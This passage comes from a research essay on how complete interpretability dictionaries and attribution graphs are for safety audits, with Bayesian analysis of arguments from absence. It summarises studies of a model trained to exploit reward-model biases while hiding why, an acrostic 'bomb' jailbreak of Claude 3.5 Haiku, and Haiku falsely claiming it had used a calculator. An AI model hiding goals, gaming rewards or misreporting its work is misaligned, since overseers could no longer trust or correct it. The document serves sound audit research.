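$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2 .$$

A feature that memorises one point makes each output depend on all three inputs at once, unlike in the true model, so the derivatives can be used to detect it. Computing them in full would take a great deal of compute, but multiplying both derivative matrices by random vectors gives an estimate with little compute. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, though some of the remaining features were still slightly inaccurate.

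Olah presents all of this with low confidence. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty with features that have large derivatives but barely fire. In a real model, a perfect match may not be desirable, because neurons that serve several concepts add derivatives unrelated to the concept in question.

### Comparing the remedies

The number of features is a poor guide to how much compute a remedy needs. Running a model with 7 billion parameters takes roughly 14 billion operations per token, while training 1,024 new features on its 3,584-dimensional activations takes about 44 million. Most of the compute for a small second dictionary therefore goes to running the model on the text. For rollouts, the model also has to generate the text.

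The data and compute in the table come mostly from work on SAEs and could differ for transcoders.

| Remedy | Data needed | Compute | Comparability with the old dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversample the topic | The usual training mix plus text on the topic, which can be synthetic | A complete new training run | Low, because even a new seed changes many features |
| Train on target text alone | Enough domain text for a whole dictionary: 49 million tokens for the medical SAEs, 400 million for the Qwen chat SAE | A complete run, usually on less text | Low, for the same reason |
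| Fine-tune on rollouts | Chat prompts and the model's own answers | A shorter run, plus generating the answers | High if the features change little, lower as they change more |
| Train a second dictionary on the error | A billion tokens per domain in the main tests; fewer than 100 million could harm general text | Few new parameters, but the model has to process all the text | Old features and labels stay exactly the same |
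| Train a transcoder adapter | About 380 million tokens of reasoning transcripts in the one published case | Training through the whole model, with the base MLPs running alongside | Not applicable, since the adapter describes only the change between two models |

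## What can be concluded from graphs of safety-relevant prompts

Researchers who trace a model for safety reasons mostly want to understand refusals, deception, hidden goals and the long transcripts of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps). These are all rare in web text. For example, the web has many stories about liars but few passages in which an AI assistant misleads its user. By the frequency argument, a web-trained dictionary will probably have a feature for lying in general but may have none for this kind of deception. The prompts that matter most for safety are therefore among those a generic dictionary covers worst.

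The usual remedies for this mismatch need examples of the target text. Someone who studies refusals can collect such examples, but someone who checks a model for a hidden goal does not know what the goal would be, and so cannot tell which text to collect. The model's own rollouts may not help either, because a model that misbehaves only in rare situations will produce few examples of the misbehavior.

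Agent transcripts are also long. With 235 active features per token, the average for Haiku's largest dictionary, a transcript of 50,000 tokens would have almost 12 million feature nodes before pruning. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can trace back from the output through only the most influential nodes and stop after a set number. Nodes they have not yet traced count as errors during this search, so stopping early leaves some influence unexplained even if the dictionary is perfect.

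### The argument from absence

Suppose a researcher traces an answer, finds no feature for deception in the graph and concludes that the model was not deceiving anyone. The argument has two premises:

1. The graph contains no feature for deception.
2. If the model had computed anything about deceiving the user, the graph would have contained such a feature.

The first premise is easy to check. The second is mainly a claim about the dictionary and may well be false for a rare concept.

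Let $p$ be the probability, before tracing, that the model performs the computation. Let $c$ be the probability that the graph shows a recognisable feature if it does. Assume for now that there are no false positives, so the feature never appears when the computation is absent. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{not seen}) = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c) + (1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.9$, this is $0.05/0.55 \approx 9\%$. With $c = 0.3$, it is $0.35/0.85 \approx 41\%$, so the graph should hardly change the researcher's belief.

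| $c$ | Chance it is present anyway, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5.3% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 7.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% |

$c$ can be as low as 0.3 even with a decent dictionary, because five conditions must all hold. The dictionary must have the feature, the feature must fire on this prompt, pruning must keep it, and the reader must recognise it from its label. The computation must also run through the MLPs and not through the choice of where to attend, which the graph does not explain. If each condition has an 80% probability of holding given that the ones before it hold, $c$ is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$.

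Tracing more prompts may add little evidence, because if the dictionary lacks the feature, every graph will miss it. Suppose the computation has a 50% probability of being present and, if it is, each graph has an independent 30% chance of showing the feature. Ten empty graphs would then lower the probability to about 3%. Now suppose instead that the dictionary has the feature with probability 1/3 and, if so, each graph shows it with probability 0.9. The first graph again has $c = 0.3$, but the chance that all ten graphs miss the computation is still about 2/3. Ten empty graphs therefore leave a 40% probability that it is present, about one percentage point lower than after the first graph.

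*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Haiku writes rhyming poems. In about half the poems, the study found features for the rhyme word before Haiku had started the line that ends in it. The paper says that in the other half Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the CLT may have lacked features for the planned words. If there are no false positives, the share of poems with visible planning is the true share multiplied by $c$, the fraction of planning cases that the CLT's features reveal. A result of 50% is therefore equally consistent with Haiku always planning and $c = 0.5$, or with Haiku planning half the time and $c = 1$.

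### What an intervention can confirm

Finding a feature doesn't prove that the computation is present either, and poor coverage makes it weaker evidence. Suppose that 10% of graphs contain a feature with a matching label when the computation is absent. If the computation initially has a 50% probability of being present, finding the feature raises that probability to $0.3/(0.3+0.1) = 75\%$ when $c = 0.3$, and to 90% when $c = 0.9$.

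When a feature appears in a graph, researchers can test its role by suppressing it in the original model and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the result holds however many other features the dictionary lacks. They can't test a missing feature this way because there is nothing to suppress.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that groups the features in a graph by what affects them and what they affect, then has a language model describe each group. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the system found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak that elicits harmful advice, and the researchers could steer the model by changing these groups. The steering shows that these groups affect the model's behavior, though the graph could still be missing other causes of the jailbreak.

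Interventions cannot confirm a feature's label, however, and some of their effects on other features are almost automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important check. Even changes in output can be partial. They found features that fire on unfamiliar names and seem to help Haiku decline questions about unknown people, but activating these features was not enough to make Haiku decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. In these experiments they generally had to change features by much more than their normal activation to get interesting effects, which suggests that the features explain only part of the behaviour.

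### Refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed published graphs of refusals come from the same paper. In one example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refused, and they traced the word "I" at the start of its apology. They then removed the main groups of features from the model to see how the answer changed.

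They also made graphs for 200 harmful prompts and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential in refusals. Some of these represent specific dangers, such as software backdoors, and fire mostly on pretraining-style text. They feed into a second group of features, which fire on many kinds of harmful request, typically in chats.

The dictionary was Haiku's 30-million-feature CLT, which Ameisen and colleagues trained on about 16 billion tokens of pretraining and fine-tuning data. Including the fine-tuning data seems to have been essential. Lindsey and colleagues note that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data "had very few refusal features". They give no numbers, but this is the closest published evidence that the SAE results on refusal carry over to the dictionaries researchers use for graphs. With a pretraining-only dictionary, the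 bleach graph might have led from features for toxic chemicals to the apology with little in between, and a reader could easily have taken that for a complete explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues treat the scarcity of refusal features as a hint about how the model learned to refuse. They suggest that pretraining teaches it many separate categories of harm and fine-tuning then connects them to a general concept of harmful requests. The connections between the specific and general features support this idea, but the scarcity adds little, because a dictionary trained on pretraining text would probably lack the general feature even if the base model had the concept. The base version of Qwen apparently did have a general concept of harmful requests.

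### Two absences in Haiku's graphs

The same paper contains a much better argument from absence. The researchers gave Haiku a phrase whose first letters spell "bomb" and asked it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word, began to comply and refused only in the next sentence. The graph for "bomb" contained features for individual letters but none that combined them, so the researchers concluded that Haiku did not know what the word would be until it had written it. The graphs for the next few words had no strong path towards a refusal.

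Here they had good reason to believe the dictionary could have shown the missing step. It had features for making a bomb, which fired when they asked Haiku directly how to make one. They fired again in the jailbreak, at about 80% of that strength, once Haiku had written "To make a bomb". These observations are a positive control, a case in which the computation is known to be present and the dictionary detects it. They also show the features can fire in the assistant's part of the conversation.

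The researchers then activated one of these features on the word "BOMB", at ten times its later strength. This activated features for harmful requests and could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating more general features for bombs raised the probability of a refusal to at most 6%. These results support their explanation that Haiku had recognised the subject but had not yet connected it with the request for instructions. The graph alone could not have shown why other features had stayed inactive, because it contains only active ones.

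In the other case, Haiku claimed to have worked out a cosine on a calculator, although it had no calculator. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, which suggested that Haiku had guessed. Lindsey and colleagues say they cannot rule out a computation that their method does not show. They could strengthen the case for a guess by tracing cosines that Haiku calculates correctly, if there are any, and checking whether the steps appear.

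These cases are not typical. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from that quarter. Even these graphs, they say, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### A hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a chat model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. Those researchers had trained the chat model on fictional documents about a study of reward models' biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit some of these biases and not to reveal why. It then also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents.

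The dictionary for this experiment was a CLT with 10 million features. Lindsey and colleagues trained it on the modified model, which avoids model shift. Its training text was pretraining data, including the fictional documents, and contained no chats or examples of biased answers, so every chat they traced was unlike that text.

The analysis still found an informative feature. On pretraining text, this feature fired almost only on mentions of the fictional study or its biases. When the researchers put 100 short questions and statements into chat format, it fired on all of them. Without the format, it fired on only one, a request for a poem, which is related to one of the biases. The researchers conclude that the model had tied the biases to its role as an assistant.

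The researchers then suppressed this and related features to test their role.

| Behaviour | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advising the user to call the emergency services, after a list of law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Encouraging the user to vote, in the same place | 56% | 0% |
| One-word answer on the best soup ingredient | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

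This is good evidence for a positive finding, and it shows that a dictionary trained without chats can sometimes explain chats. The frequency argument helps explain why. The dictionary's training text included the fictional documents, and therefore the concept of reward-model biases. A dictionary trained on ordinary web text would probably have had no feature for that concept.

Five other features seemed related to the biases, but the passages that activated them most were harder to interpret. These features fired in 19% to 100% of the chats and in at most 3% of the same texts without the chat format. A researcher who relied on the example passages might have overlooked them.

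A real audit would be harder because Lindsey and colleagues knew what the goal was and had documents describing it. A goal that emerged during reinforcement learning might not appear in any document. A developer could still train the dictionary on all the text its model had seen, which would at least cover goals that came from the text.

The soup example also shows that finding the goal does not explain all of the behaviour. Most of the push towards "chocolate" came from ordinary cooking features rather than the bias features. Training had apparently also taught the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes.

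### Transcoders for Llama 2

Researchers outside Anthropic often have much less computing power, and their dictionaries can be far weaker. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for Llama-2-7B-chat and compared graphs of harmless prompts and jailbreaks. They do not name the training text, so readers cannot tell whether it contained any chats.

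Each transcoder has only 4,096 features, or one per dimension of the model's activations, although 32 or more per dimension is common. The transcoders were trained for 15,000 steps with a batch size of 256. If the batch size is measured in tokens, that is 3.8 million tokens, about 1% as many as the Qwen SAEs for web text and chats were trained on.

The main graphs cover layers 0 to 5 of 32, although one passage in the paper refers to the first ten layers. Features in later layers cannot appear in these graphs, so $c$ is zero for any computation that takes place there. Wagle and colleagues say that safety-relevant computation seems to extend into those later layers. When they extended the graphs to layer 15, the correlation between their measure of changed paths and jailbreak success fell from 0.46 to 0.21. They attribute this to poor transcoders in several of the added layers.

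Even within the first six layers, the transcoders' fit varies greatly. In an early version, 99.29% of the features in layer 0 were dead, leaving about 29 live. Wagle and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty there and in four other early layers, and report no dead features in the final transcoders. They also report that the transcoders explain more than 98% of the variance in every layer, but their layer-by-layer figures are 21% for layer 3 and 44% for layer 5.

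The error nodes guarantee that the corrected model closely matches the original with any transcoder, so the KL divergence of 0.0027, which the paper presents as a sign of high fidelity, doesn't show that the transcoders are accurate. In a separate test on ten samples, the divergence was 0.0014 with the error nodes and 46.96 without them, which suggests that the transcoders alone reproduce very little of the model's behaviour. The absence of a safety feature from these graphs is therefore almost no evidence that the model didn't use one.

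### Graphs in safety audits

Developers have started to use interpretability when they assess new models. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a research digest, credits the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with introducing such audits. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs and SAE features among the methods the company "experimented" with in its alignment assessment. The graphs are one of several sources of evidence in that assessment, which also draws on automated tests of the model's behaviour, a review of training data, and reports from pilot users and outside testers.

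According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview with an SAE trained on a middle layer of a snapshot taken after the main pretraining stage. The SAE's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Using such a snapshot should reduce model shift, but whether the SAE covers rare kinds of deception still depends on its training text.

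Researchers can reasonably disagree about how much incomplete dictionaries matter. One view is that graphs only supply hypotheses, so gaps are tolerable if researchers then test those hypotheses with interventions. Lindsey and colleagues describe their own graphs this way. They argue that finding the right explanation is often harder than testing it, and that guessing will become less reliable as models grow more capable. When the method works, they say, an experienced reader can spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Such a method can be valuable even if it fails on most prompts.

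The opposing view is that an audit must also support conclusions about problems it did not find, which requires a value for $c$. No published estimate of $c$ for attribution graphs was found. Interventions cannot provide one, because researchers can only intervene on features in the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues also largely accept this view. They write that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update" towards believing a model is safe.

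The two views are compatible because they concern different questions. A graph that explains one important cause is useful when researchers want to know why a model behaved badly, but an incomplete dictionary is a serious weakness when they want to rule out a behaviour nobody has seen. Researchers can go wrong if they trust a method to rule out unseen behaviours because it has explained known ones.

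Google DeepMind's interpretability team became more sceptical of the dictionaries themselves. In 2025, after the tests on harmful intent, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team would give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Because nobody knows a model's true features, the team had judged SAEs by their usefulness on a practical task, and a simple linear probe had done better. Results from other groups supported the same conclusion. The team still considered SAEs a reasonable tool for exploring a model when researchers do not know what to look for.

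DeepMind's tests also show that failing to find a feature does not prove that the model lacks the concept. Someone who searched the SAE for one clear feature for harmful intent could have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent it, although the probe detected it easily. But DeepMind tested SAEs as classifiers, not transcoders in attribution graphs, and it did not abandon dictionaries altogether, since it released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

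### What a report on a graph should state

A reader can judge a graph of a safety-relevant prompt only with some information about the dictionary and the tests behind it.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Sources, shares of web text and chats, number of tokens, chat template, and the model that supplied the activations | Shows whether the relevant concepts were common enough to get features |
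| Errors | Replacement and completeness scores for the prompt and for matched control prompts, at the same pruning threshold | Shows whether the dictionary fits this prompt unusually badly |
| Positive control | How often the graphs show a related computation that is known to be present | Gives an estimate of $c$ |
| Interventions | Which features the researchers changed, by how much, and how the model's output changed | Shows whether the features in the graph have the proposed effect |

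The positive control matters most for an argument from absence, and a few examples are not enough. If the graphs show the known computation in all of $n$ independent controls, the 95% lower confidence limit for $c$ is

$$c_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Ten successes out of ten give a lower limit of 0.74 on the success rate, and reaching 0.9 takes about 30 out of 30. The single success in the hidden-goal experiment gives a limit of 0.05. Researchers could obtain more controls by planting different goals in copies of a model and asking colleagues who do not know the goals to look for them. The dictionary should not be trained on extra text about the planted goals, because an auditor would not have such text for an unknown goal.

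Researchers could then usefully report that they found no feature for a suspected goal in graphs of 40 chats. They would add that they trained the dictionary on the traced model, with equal shares of web text and the model's own chats, and that the scores were about the same as on harmless control chats. They would also report that they had found 17 of 20 planted goals using graphs from the same dictionary. With $c = 0.85$ and a prior probability of 50%, a reader could estimate about a 13% chance that the goal is present anyway, or higher if a real goal would be harder to recognise than a planted one.
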